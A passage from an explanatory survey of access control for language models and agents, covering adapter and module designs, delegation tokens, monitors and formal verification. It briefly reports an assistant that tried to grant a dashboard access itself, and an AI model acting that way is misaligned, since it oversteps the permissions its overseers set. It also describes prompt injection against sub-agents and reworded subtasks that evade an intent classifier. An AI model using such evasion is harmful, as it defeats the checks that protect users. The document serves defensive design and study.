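To avoid training so many models, Tiwari and colleagues start with one trained on public data and freeze its weights. For each domain, they add a small set of new weights, called an expert, and train it on that domain alone. For GPT-2, the experts they chose had 14.1 million trainable weights and performed almost as well as a full copy of the model, which had 117 million. If the merger expert stays switched off, its weights don't affect the answer.

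The choice between the remaining experts can still leak information. Models with experts usually learn this choice, called gating, from all the training data. Suppose the company secretly plans to buy its supplier Dupont. A gate trained on the merger files might send every question about Dupont to the corporate finance expert, and the answers would hint at the plan even with the merger expert off.

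Tiwari and colleagues therefore designed gates that are meant to use only the domains a user may access. One gate converts the user's text and each permitted domain into a list of 768 numbers, then picks the domains whose lists are most similar to the text's. By default, the system runs the three best experts and averages their predictions, giving more weight to those that have been more accurate on the text so far.

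A faster gate designed for large numbers of domains seems not to meet the definition. It sorts all domains into groups in advance and later searches only the group closest to the user's text. Tiwari and colleagues recalculate the centre of each group from the permitted domains, but the groups still depend on every domain. A change in the merger files could therefore move two permitted domains into different groups and change which experts answer. The slower gate doesn't have this problem because it compares the text with each permitted domain.

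The experiments used 500 randomly chosen access policies for the Reddit forums. Perplexity was on average 11.5% lower than the public model's with one forum accessible, and about 38% lower with all 50. Fine-tuning a single model on everything, with no protection, lowered it by 48%. For code from 79 GitHub repositories, perplexity fell by 44–62% with all repositories accessible, compared with roughly 75% for the unprotected model. The system added at most 1.9% to the response time, but only because it ran its three experts on three processors at once.

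To apply the merger rule, the company could create experts for purchasing, personnel and the merger. Suppose Ana has clearance only for purchasing and asks whether to renew Dupont's contract:

1. The login system identifies her and looks up her access policy, which lists only purchasing.
2. The gate considers only the purchasing expert.
3. The public model and the purchasing expert produce the answer.

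None of these parts has processed the merger files, so the formula holds whatever the files contain. The trusted base includes the login system, the access policies, the gate and the sorting of files into domains. If someone has saved a memo about the merger in the purchasing folder, Ana's model may learn about the merger from it. The formula would still hold, because it covers only the files in the merger folder, not everything written about the merger.

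### Permissioned LLMs

Jayaraman and colleagues use a similar structure with larger models. They fine-tune LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model, on separate domains. They define access control as correct if the system generates every response to every user using only weights affected by domains that the user may access, along with weights that no domain affected.

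They propose three designs:

- Activate trains one adapter per domain and switches on those the user may access. With more than two active adapters, they interfere so much that the quality of the answers collapses.
- Merge combines the adapters for a known set of domains into one. It copes better with several domains, but quality still falls as the number grows.
- Union trains a new adapter on the combined data for each set of domains that some user may access. It gives the best answers but needs the most training.

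Jayaraman and colleagues also wanted auditors to be able to check a finished system without relying on the proof. The auditor logs in as users with different permissions, sends the same queries and compares the responses. One measure, the Utility Gap Index, is the difference in answer quality between the right adapter and the wrong one. Another, the Domain Distinguishability Index, uses membership inference attacks, which are attempts to determine from a model's predictions whether a text was in its training data. The auditor activates one domain and measures how well the attack separates that domain's training texts from those of another domain.

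Jayaraman and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five public datasets. With one active domain, the attacks on Llama ranked a text from the active domain above one from another domain 93–100% of the time on four of the datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. The utility gap varied much more. It reached about 0.5 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions in ten domains, but was close to zero on PubMedQA. They had divided that medical dataset into artificial domains with very similar content, so the wrong adapter answered about as well as the right one.

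A high distinguishability score shows that the adapters differ in the expected way, but it doesn't rule out a leak. If one sentence from the merger files had ended up in the purchasing data, it would hardly change an average over thousands of texts. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only as good as the best available attack. The stronger evidence for their designs is that the restricted adapter takes no part in the answer. The audit is more useful for finding programming mistakes, such as a wrong entry in the table that matches users to adapters.

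The guarantee also covers only what the model learns during fine-tuning. If the frozen model learned about a merger from a leaked web document, switching off an adapter does not remove that knowledge.

### Allowing a small influence

Strict noninterference can take a lot of resources, so Tiwari and colleagues suggest a weaker version for future work. It allows the probability of any set of outputs to differ between D and D′ by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε measures the permitted leak. With ε = 0.1, changing all the merger files could raise or lower the probability of an answer by at most about 10%.

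Differential privacy, a much older technique, sets a similar limit but usually protects one training example at a time. It also applies to every user, so staff with clearance would benefit as little from the merger files as staff without it. Tiwari and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-2 lost between 1% and 40% in accuracy even at ε = 8. That setting allows one example to change the probability of an output by a factor of almost 3,000, and the guarantee is even weaker for a folder of related documents.

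*DOMBA* (2024) combines the predictions of two models, each fine-tuned on data from different access levels. Suppose the model trained on the merger files gives "Dupont" a 40% probability after the words "We plan to buy", and the other model gives it 0.1%. *DOMBA* uses the minimum, 0.1%, because the arithmetic mean, about 20%, would reveal the secret. A further fine-tuning stage adds access control.

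Taking the minimum stops one model from making a secret word likely by itself, but it does not give noninterference. If the merger files make a word less likely in one model than in the other, they lower the minimum and so change the output.

### Facts kept outside the weights

In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) try to keep facts out of the weights from the start of training. They store each fact in a database as an entity, a relation and a value, for example "Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769". One language model inserts lookup requests into the training text wherever such a fact appears. The model being trained learns to write the request but is not trained to predict the value that comes back. When someone later asks when Napoleon was born, the model requests the date and continues with the database's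 answer.

Zhao and colleagues trained models with up to 382 million weights on about three billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Wikipedia, which gave a database of 54.6 million facts. To test whether deleting entries makes a model forget, they fine-tuned a model with a billion weights on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then deleted the entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never learned the deleted facts, and performance on other questions did not fall.

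The results were less clear for the Wikipedia facts:

| Model with 382 million weights | Short factual completions (T-REx) | Facts supported in biographies (FactScore) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0% | 14.0% |
| Lookup training, database on | 58.1% | 31.9% |
| Lookup training, database off | 38.5% | 12.8% |

With the database off, the model still completed more than a third of the T-REx statements correctly. Some of these were probably easy to guess, but Zhao and colleagues also say that some knowledge remains in the weights. The training method allows this because the value usually appears again in the sentence after the lookup, where it does count towards training. The model can copy the value from the lookup result, but nothing stops the model from storing it in its weights as well.

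The method therefore reduces memorisation without satisfying the formula. It also covers only facts that fit the database's format, such as the name of a company's merger target, so it would not cover the company's negotiating strategy.

### Gradient-routed modules

AI developers face a larger version of the merger problem. Knowledge of virology helps a laboratory develop vaccines but may also help someone build a weapon, and training a separate frontier model for each group of users would cost too much. In July 2026, AE Studio and Anthropic published a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). GRAM gives every layer of the model a small module for each restricted subject. After training, the developer can delete the virology modules for most users and keep them for a trusted laboratory.

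Training depends on the kind of text:

- For virology text, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, but the general weights learn from it only some of the time.
- For general text, the general weights always learn. Some of the time, the program also switches on a randomly chosen module, so that the general weights work well with or without it.

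Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simple version in which the general weights stay frozen while the model learns from restricted text. In the main experiments, Roland and colleagues updated the general weights on such text with a probability of 30% or 50%. This makes the model better at the subject when the module is on, but the general weights then learn from restricted data.

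For noninterference, the general weights must be independent of the restricted data, which would require both probabilities to be zero. When a random module is on during general text, the general weights adjust to its output, which depends on what the module has learned from restricted data.

Roland and colleagues therefore rely on measurement, comparing GRAM with data filtering, in which they train a separate model from scratch without the restricted text. Their measure, the compute ratio, is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the tested model's prediction error. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the tested model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training.

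The smallest experiment used models with 26 million weights, trained on two million children's stories, with four of the 48 topics restricted. On topics meant to be kept, GRAM scored an average of 0.95 and the filtered models scored 0.96. On one removed topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65. A model trained without any stories about deadlines can still predict much of one, because most of the language in it also appears in other stories.

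The next experiment used models with 800 million weights, 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module removed the subject nearly as effectively as filtering, and performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model. One training run produced a model with 16 possible configurations, since each of the four modules can be on or off.

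Roland and colleagues then tried to restore the removed subjects by fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens of restricted text. GRAM and filtering both resisted this well. MaxEnt, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, had only suppressed it, since fine-tuning restored performance almost to the ordinary model's level. Roland and colleagues say their test represents a limited adversary, and they expect partial recovery with more data, even from filtered models.

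They also trained GRAM models of seven sizes, from 50 million to five billion weights. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. Larger models without the virology module fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size, but they were still better at virology than smaller ones without it.

The experiments measured next-word prediction and not whether someone could use the model for a dangerous task. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and does not know whether it will.

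LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM in the main comparison. Roland and colleagues trained the base model for LoRA only on general text, then added an adapter for each subject. Removing the adapters leaves a filtered model, so LoRA meets the formula by construction, while GRAM only approximates it. But GRAM's modules worked well together, whereas switching on all four LoRA adapters made performance worse on every subject.

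GRAM also works better when labels are missing. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from a random half of the data, filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general, so the base model learned restricted subjects from it. GRAM switched on all its modules for unlabelled text, and much of the restricted knowledge still went to the right module. As a result, GRAM removed restricted knowledge much better than filtering did. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because real labelling mistakes often follow a pattern.

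To apply GRAM to the merger rule, the company would have to train a model from scratch with a merger module, then delete that module from Ana's copy. With the settings of the 800-million-weight experiment, the general weights would still learn from about half of the merger batches. The company could measure how well Ana's model predicts merger documents, but even if it predicted them poorly on average, it could still have learned the name Dupont. GRAM might make that leak less likely, but it doesn't satisfy the rule.

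### Shrinking the computation

Instead of separating knowledge by its source, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, limit how much of a model's computation each request can use. They rewrite selected weight matrices, the tables of numbers that a model uses to transform its internal data, as sums of simple components:

```
W(g) = b1·a1 + b2·a2 + … + bg·ag
```

The privilege level g determines how many of its components the model uses. Training alternates between levels so that the model still works when some components are missing. One part of the system collects information about each request, another chooses g, and a third applies it inside the model.

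Rauba and colleagues tested Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, on tasks such as checking whether brackets are balanced. Accuracy fell as g decreased, especially on harder examples. A system that started with a low g and raised it whenever the model was uncertain reached targets of 80%, 90% and 95% accuracy with a lower average g than a fixed setting needed. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, reducing g in selected parts of the network made the model worse at chemistry, or at chemistry and biology together, without making it much worse at other subjects.

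Every component may have learned from the whole dataset, so no setting that leaves a useful model guarantees that a given file has no influence. Raising the level when the model is uncertain could restore a restricted subject just when someone asks a difficult question about it, unless the user's clearance sets a maximum. Rauba and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety on its own and that clever prompts or fine-tuning may recover suppressed abilities.

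### Measured and proved absence

The designs differ in whether the weights that answer an uncleared user have learned from restricted data:

| Design | Influence of restricted data on the answer | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each access policy | none | construction |
| Expert modules (Tiwari and colleagues), slower gate | none | construction |
| Permissioned LLMs (Jayaraman and colleagues) | none from fine-tuning | construction, with audits |
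| LoRA on a filtered base (Roland and colleagues) | none | construction |
| Minimum of two models (*DOMBA*) | limited | method of combination |
| External database (Zhao and colleagues) | some | measurement |
| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | some | measurement |
| Reduced computation (Rauba and colleagues) | possibly all | measurement |

A design that satisfies the formula does so for every prompt, including those nobody has tried. Fine-tuning can't recover the merger files either, because the weights are the same as they would be if the files had never existed. If the absence of knowledge has only been measured, however, the result holds only for the tests used. MaxEnt appeared to remove knowledge until Roland and colleagues recovered it by fine-tuning the model, and a stronger attack might recover knowledge that GRAM appears to remove.

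The proof assumes that the domains have the right contents and that the software uses the right weights. For a broad subject such as virology, nobody can label every relevant sentence on the web, so a developer may reasonably prefer GRAM's good measurements to a proof that relies on incomplete labels. The company knows where most of its merger files are, so it can use a design that satisfies the formula.

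### Knowledge that comes back

Noninterference protects data, but a model may gain the same knowledge from other sources. In one test, Tiwari and colleagues made the forum or repository that matched the user's text inaccessible. Predictions were much worse when few other domains were available. When many were available, the greatest improvement over the public model was only 8% lower for Reddit and 4% lower for Python code than with the matching domain accessible. The other experts almost made up for the missing one without breaching the access policy.

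A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. In a LessWrong discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, one participant asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models could learn continually and work out whatever they lacked. The reply was that the same question applies to data filtering and that both still help. Someone who wanted a model to work out virology from its prompt might have to supply millions of tokens, which takes computation, and the developer of a closed model could monitor the prompt and intervene.

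The reply is reasonable for large technical subjects, but nobody can monitor prompts in this way once the weights are public. Anthropic also says that some dangerous abilities may be too closely connected with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

The argument from cost is much weaker for the merger, because the secret is a single fact. Ana may be allowed to read a law firm's invoice for "acquisition advice", a travel booking to Dupont's head office and a note postponing the renewal of Dupont's contract. Her model has never learned from the merger files, but if she puts those documents in its prompt, it may well guess that there is a merger.

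## Do permissions that are safe one by one stay safe together?

Ana has permission to read each of the three documents that together reveal the merger. Permissions to act can also be safe individually but unsafe together, often because one component acts on behalf of another.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a well-known case from the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer, who had no permission to change the billing file, named it as the file for the debugging output. The compiler did have permission, and it overwrote the records.

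A confused deputy is a component that has legitimate rights and uses them for someone who lacks them. The compiler had two authorities, its own and the customer's, and couldn't specify which one it was using when it opened a file. Checking file names didn't solve the problem, because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and a list of forbidden files would have needed updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare then added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

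The finance assistant has the same weakness. Suppose a clerk who isn't allowed to see payroll data asks it for a colleague's salary. The planning model is allowed to read payroll records, so a monitor that checks only the planning model's rights will allow the request.

The person making the request may intend no harm. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a product developer describes testing an assistant meant to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, and the assistant tried to grant the access itself. If such an assistant runs under a shared administrator account, the attempt succeeds and the log shows only the administrator.

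### Capability tokens

Hardy concluded that the compiler needed capability tokens. It would hold one token for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. Since a token both identifies a file and grants access to it, the compiler would never have to look up a file name or choose which authority to use. A customer without a token for the billing file could not direct the debugging output there.

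In the finance assistant, the clerk's login could supply the tokens for each request. The clerk has no payroll token, so the planning model could not open the salary record unless it had a payroll token of its own. Hardy's compiler was ordinary code that would always use the customer's token for the customer's output, but a language model with two tokens may use the wrong one after a prompt injection. It is safer to give the model only the tokens that the current task needs.

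According to Biometric Update, the web standard OAuth Token Exchange lets an agent act for a user while the system records both identities, and another standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a request specify one action on one resource. Neither standard determines what the user may delegate, so the organisation must decide that and the receiving system must enforce it.

### Delegation that can only shrink

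When components pass rights to each other, the usual rule is that a component may pass on only rights that it already has. If σ(i) is the set of rights at step i of a chain, then

```
σ(i+1) ⊆ σ(i)
```

Suppose a user asks the finance assistant to pay invoice 17 from Dupont and confirm the payment by mail. The planning model gives part of its rights to a payment sub-agent, which gives part of those to another sub-agent that checks the bank details:

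| Step | Component | Rights for this task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Planning model | read the supplier list, pay invoice 17, send mail to Dupont |
| 1 | Payment sub-agent | read the supplier list, pay invoice 17 |
| 2 | Checking sub-agent | read the supplier list |

If a line in the invoice tricks the checking sub-agent into requesting a payment, the monitor refuses because the sub-agent's token does not include the right to pay. Adding sub-agents below it cannot restore that right. But the checking sub-agent can still report that false bank details are correct. If the payment sub-agent, which has the right to pay, acts on that report, it becomes a confused deputy.

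The rule also applies to each token separately. Suppose the planning model's token let it pay Dupont up to €5,000 a day, and the model gave a copy to each of two sub-agents. Neither sub-agent would have more authority than the planning model, but together they could pay Dupont €10,000 a day. The payment gateway prevents this by keeping one running total for all components.

### SentinelAgent

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) formalises delegation chains for US federal agencies. Each token records who is delegating to whom, the permitted actions, a description of the task, the policies that apply and an expiry time. It also contains a hash, a short code computed from the previous token, so that any change to that token can be detected. A central service of about 350 lines of code checks and signs every token, and tools accept only signed ones.

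The service is meant to maintain seven properties:

| Property | How the service checks it |
|---|---|
| Authority only shrinks | compares two sets |
| Policies carry over, and later steps may only add to them | compares two sets |
| An auditor can trace each action to the person who started the chain | follows the hashes |
| Revoking a token limits further damage | checks before every high-risk call, at intervals for medium risk, afterwards for low risk |
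| Only listed calls to other software run | looks up the call |
| Only listed types of output come back | looks up the output's tag |
| Each subtask serves the original request | uses a keyword filter and a classifier |

Patil describes all the checks except the last as deterministic. The last, the intent check, uses a small language model to judge whether the subtask contradicts the original request. Without further training, the model caught 1.7% of malicious subtasks. Fine-tuning on 190 examples raised this to 88.3%, but in a separate test with carefully reworded subtasks, the intent check caught only 13%. Patil argues that no deterministic check could do this job for ordinary language, because the same words can describe a harmless or a harmful task. For example, an agency could request statistics on denied benefit claims to find mistakes or to deny more claims.

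The deterministic checks have gaps too. In one of Patil's examples, an agent is allowed to query medical records. When it tries to send them to an outside address, the service blocks the call because it isn't on the list. The agent then makes a permitted query and produces a demographic profile, which the service blocks because only records, summaries and counts may be returned. But the service would let through any output tagged "summary", whatever it contained, so this check depends on accurate tagging.

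On a benchmark of 516 scenarios, the system stopped all 150 attacks and none of the 366 legitimate requests. The list of permitted calls alone stopped 86.7% of the attacks. But Patil designed both the benchmark and the defence, and constructed each category of attack so that at least one check could catch it. The result therefore shows that the checks work as intended, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would handle attacks devised by someone else. The central service is a single point of failure, because an attacker who controls it can sign any token. Patil suggests requiring signatures from two of three copies.

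### Can a component ever acquire a given right?

Before deployment, the company might want to know whether the checking sub-agent could ever obtain the right to pay. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question for systems whose access matrix changes over time. A fixed list of commands specifies the possible changes. Each command tests whether certain rights are present, and if so it can add or remove rights and create or delete components and resources. With simplified names, one of their examples is:

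```
command share_read(owner, friend, file)
  if own in (owner, file)
  then enter read into (friend, file)
end
```

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether any sequence of commands can add a given right to a matrix cell that did not contain it before.

They did so by making an access matrix imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

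1. Each component represents one square of the tape and owns the component that represents the next square, which keeps the squares in order.
2. The rights that a component has over itself record the symbol in its square. One component also has a right that records the machine's current state.
3. Each command carries out one step of the machine by deleting the old symbol and state and entering the new ones. If the machine needs more tape, the command creates another component.
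4. One particular right appears only when the machine reaches its final state.

An algorithm that answers the question would therefore have to decide whether any given computation halts, which is impossible. Ray's proof about policies with two counters relies on the same impossibility.

Despite the theorem, engineers can still prove that a particular system is safe. Limiting the number of components also makes the question decidable, though not necessarily easy. Harrison and colleagues showed that even if nothing new can be created, the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, so solving it probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

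Sandhu (1992), in *The Typed Access Matrix Model*, reviews restricted systems for which an algorithm exists:

- Each command makes only one change. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that the original proof for this case wrongly ignored deletions, and they repaired it. Such systems have little practical use, because a command that creates a component cannot also give its creator any rights over it.
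- Each command tests only one right, and nothing can be deleted. If commands may test two rights, the question becomes undecidable again.
- The take-grant model has a small fixed set of rules for passing on rights. The time needed to analyse it grows only in proportion to its size.
- Every component has a permanent type, the rules about which types may create which others contain no cycles, and any deleted right can be granted again, so the analysis can ignore deletions.

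Sandhu considers systems with permanent types adequate for most practical policies. To use this approach, the company could let planning models create payment sub-agents and payment sub-agents create checking sub-agents, but never the reverse. A framework that lets any agent start any other kind of agent does not meet the condition.

The question is even easier to answer if components can pass on rights but nobody can add new ones, because every right must then have existed at the start. The company can list the components that start with the right to pay and follow the delegation paths from them. If no path reaches the checking sub-agent, it will never have that right.

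An agent may be able to influence how rights are used even if it cannot acquire them. For example, Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent may be unable to read sensitive data but able to approve another agent's access. Parisel proposes drawing an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second can read, or if the two can exchange messages. The arrow is kept only if the resources involved are far enough apart in the organisation to meet a threshold set by the company. An agent's autonomy then includes the actions of every agent it can reach along the arrows. In the finance assistant, an arrow could run from the checking sub-agent to the payment sub-agent even though the checking sub-agent cannot pay anyone. The graph helps reviewers decide where to add checks, but it does not enforce anything, and an arrow shows only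 that influence is possible.

### Permitted steps that break a rule together

Even if every component has exactly the rights it should, a series of permitted actions can break a rule about the whole task. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey and colleagues call this a compositional authorization failure. They consider a five-part policy covering the user's intent, the purpose of a disclosure, the origin of data, consent and delegation. A monitor can check four of these parts on a single run if it has the right information.

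Consent is one of the four. Suppose a user agrees to share a limited amount of calendar information. An assistant may stay within the limit with every message and still exceed it in total. Pandey and colleagues tested two language models on a calendar task of this kind, with 60 runs for each of three guards:

| Guard | Runs by Qwen3-30B that broke the consent rule | Runs by Gemma-4 that broke it |
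|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Compares each action with the declared purpose | 20 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Adds up everything disclosed so far | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The guard that compared each action with the purpose made no measurable difference, because no single disclosure looked wrong. The guard that kept a running total prevented the failure and blocked none of 120 harmless control runs. It works like the payment gateway, and it can succeed because the consent rule is a safety property. The Gemma-4 results show that some models do not make this mistake on this task, even without a guard.

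### When neither run is at fault

Rules about purpose are harder to enforce. Suppose a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when she is free or busy. The assistant may use that information to choose which slots to offer, but the choice must not depend on why a slot is busy. Pandey and colleagues compare two situations in which the same slots are free:

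| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Reason that one slot is busy | an ordinary meeting | a confidential job interview |
| Slot that the assistant offers | slot 10 | slot 11 |

Both offers are acceptable because both slots are free. But if the interview caused the change, someone who knows how the assistant behaves could infer from the offer of slot 11 that an interview is taking place.

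The purpose rule applies to every pair of runs, t and t′:

```
if    low(t) = low(t′)  and  D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′))
then  α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))
```

Here `low` is the request and its declared purpose, and `hi` is the sensitive context, the full calendar. The function D extracts from `hi` what the purpose allows the assistant to use, which is whether each slot is free. `obs` is what the assistant sends, and α keeps the parts that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered and any reasons given. The rule is a form of noninterference with deliberate release, because it lets the free and busy times affect the message but not the reasons a slot is busy.

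Clarkson and Schneider coined the term hyperproperty for a condition on a set of runs. The purpose rule is a 2-safety hyperproperty, meaning that two finite runs are enough to show any violation.

No monitor that observes one run at a time can detect such a violation without ever raising a false alarm. The proof takes three steps:

1. Compare any run with itself. The request, the calendar and the offer are all the same, so every run satisfies the rule on its own.
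2. If a monitor never raises a false alarm, it never flags a run that satisfies the rule on its own. It therefore never flags any run.
3. A monitor that never flags a run detects no violations.

The proof holds however the monitor reaches its decisions, so a better language model or more information about the run would not change the result. It does, however, use a strict definition of a false alarm. Suppose the assistant's recorded reasoning includes "avoid slot 10 because of the interview". A reviewer could reasonably treat this as evidence of a leak, but flagging the run would still count as a false alarm under that definition. Single-run monitors can therefore be useful for purpose rules, but only if designers accept false alarms in this sense.

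The theorem also matters only if the assistant can choose what to disclose. If another rule requires it to offer the earliest free slot, the free and busy times determine the answer. A monitor with access to those times can then check each run separately, but the assistant can no longer offer a later slot, even when it has a good reason.

### What the model judges could detect

To illustrate the theorem, Pandey and colleagues gave nine language models ten versions of the scheduling example, three times each. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They first judged each action separately, then received both runs together:

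| Test | Result out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Runs from a violating pair, one action at a time | eight models blocked none, Kimi-K2.6 blocked 3 |
| Harmless runs, one action at a time | seven models blocked none, DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked 2, Kimi-K2.6 blocked 1 |
| Openly forbidden forwarding of data | all nine models blocked 30 |
| Both runs of a violating pair together | eight models flagged 30, Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17 |

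The information needed to detect the violation was missing in the first result, so that result is not a failure of judgement. Llama-4-Maverick's 17 correct answers show that a model can still overlook a violation when it has both runs. The published counts do not include how often the models flagged harmless pairs, so they don't show how many false alarms such a comparison would raise.

Pandey and colleagues also reviewed six designs for protecting agents, including CaMeL and FIDES. They judged each from its published description, without running the code, and assumed the strongest monitoring the description supported. FIDES covered seven of their eight classes of failure. None of the six compares separate runs, so none can detect purpose violations without false alarms.

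### Comparing runs and its limits

Designers can search for violating pairs before deployment. AL-SYNTH, a program by Pandey and colleagues, takes two copies of a formal model of the agent and uses an SMT solver to search for two runs with the same request and the same free and busy times but different offers. Every action in both runs must also pass its own check. AL-SYNTH finds the shortest such pair, up to a chosen length. However, its result applies only to the formal model, and nobody has a complete formal model of what a language model will do.

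An auditor can test a real agent by changing the reason for a busy slot, keeping everything else fixed and comparing the offers. Because a language model's answers vary by chance, the auditor has to test whether the reason changes the probability of each offer.

One run is not enough to answer that question. Suppose the assistant offers slot 11. It could be choosing between free slots at random, or it could be choosing slot 11 whenever there is an interview. A monitor that receives only the request, the free and busy times and the offer must treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

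Many runs give better evidence but never certainty, because the leak may be too small to detect in the sample. Suppose the assistant offers slot 10 in 50% of runs with an ordinary meeting and 30% of runs with an interview. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of a miss), an auditor would need about 90 runs of each kind to detect the difference. If the figures were 50% and 49%, the auditor would need about 39,000 of each.

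Pandey and colleagues used paired conditions to audit Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no leak in 80 runs. With 95% confidence, the leak rate was below 3.7% for the situations tested. Their first analysis had reported a statistically significant leak, but when they read the messages, they found that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions and their software had counted a harmless difference in wording as a leak. The result of such an audit therefore depends on choosing α well.

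A designer who wants to detect purpose violations must either compare runs or accept false alarms. The designer can compare runs in occasional audits or while the system is in use, when each check requires at least one extra run. A monitor that doesn't compare runs could block every message after the assistant has read the reasons in the calendar, but this would stop nearly all of the assistant's useful work.

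Designers can also prevent the violation instead of detecting it. Pandey and colleagues suggest generating each message from only the information that the purpose allows. A separate component would receive the free and busy times without the reasons, then write the offer. The offer could not depend on the interview, but the component also could not suggest moving an unimportant meeting, because it would have no information about which meetings matter.

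## Can the enforcing software itself be proved correct?

The scheduling assistant keeps the job interview secret only if the code that removes the reasons from the calendar works. All the barriers described so far depend on such code, and code has bugs. For example, Garby and colleagues found several cases where CaMeL's interpreter fails to track labels.

Testing can find such bugs but cannot show that none remain. Formal verification can show this, within limits. Engineers state in logic what a program must do and prove that its code does it, and another program checks every step of the proof. Nobody can prove in this way that a language model behaves well, because nobody has stated precisely what good behaviour is. A monitor, by contrast, is ordinary code, and its specification can be short.

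For the payment gateway, the specification might be "the day's total for a supplier never exceeds €5,000". The proof is an induction on the number of requests:

- Before the first request, the total is zero.
- Suppose the total is at most €5,000 when a request arrives. If the payment would take it above €5,000, the code refuses and the total stays the same. Otherwise the code pays, and the new total is at most €5,000.

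The total therefore stays within the limit after any number of requests. The proof uses no facts about the planning model, so the result holds even if an attacker chooses every request.

But the specification has the same gap that the solver found in the Cedar rule. A refund booked as a negative payment lowers the total, which allows a single transfer above €5,000. The proof remains valid because it covers only the total.

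### The seL4 kernel

Engineers have already verified a much harder piece of enforcing software, the seL4 microkernel. A kernel is the central part of an operating system, which controls the memory and the hardware. A microkernel contains only the essentials, and services such as file systems run outside it as separate programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, explains that the kernel isolates these programs from each other, which limits the damage if one of them fails. A small kernel is also easier to verify, and seL4's developers were the first to verify one. Small size alone does not make a kernel safe, and Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems built on microkernels.

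Klein (2009) and 12 co-authors proved that seL4's C code follows its specification, assuming that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. A later proof shows that the machine code does what the C code does, so on some processors users no longer have to trust the compiler. Other later proofs show that the specification isolates programs, so that one program cannot change another's data, interfere with its access to resources, or learn its information without authorisation.

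If the finance assistant's document reader and payment gateway ran as separate programs on seL4, an attacker who controlled the reader could not alter the gateway's running totals. The company would have to set the system up correctly, since the theorem does not apply if the reader has permission to write to the gateway's memory.

The project publishes its remaining assumptions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they include:

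- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of boot code are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that access memory directly, without going through the processor, are absent or well behaved. A faulty network card could otherwise overwrite the kernel.
- The hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. The developers know that this is false, so the confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing.

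They also rely on Isabelle/HOL, the program that checked most of the proofs. They consider this a minor risk because checking a proof is easy for a computer, and they advise anyone who is concerned to focus on the other assumptions instead.

The defects found since then support this advice. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, but it has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the developers' own account, but outside researchers had a similar experience with CompCert, a verified C compiler. They tested it for about six years of processor time without seeing a kind of error that they had found in every other compiler.

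### Containment verification

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies the idea to agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent's loop and passes each of the model's requests to the right tool. The paper uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and its argument has four steps.

First, they treat the model as a source of arbitrary actions. In the Dafny code, the language model is a procedure with no body that returns a value of type `Action`. The verifier can't assume which value it will return, so a proof succeeds only if it works for all of them. Programmers call this havoc. The proof therefore covers a model that follows an injected instruction, and any future model, because each can only return some value of that type.

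Second, they write an abstract specification of the framework as a simple machine. At each step, the machine starts in a state s, receives an action a, produces an event e and moves to a state s′. An event represents an effect on the outside world, such as reading a file, or no effect if the action is refused. The safety rule is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must meet. Dafny proves that the abstract machine meets it for every sequence of actions.

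Third, they prove that a detailed model of the implementation refines the specification, which means that the specification permits a matching step for everything the implementation does. One relation, R, determines which states of the two machines correspond, and another, Q, does the same for events. With M for the specification and I for the implementation, refinement requires:

```
start:   the two initial states are related by R
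step:    if sM and sI are related by R, and the implementation
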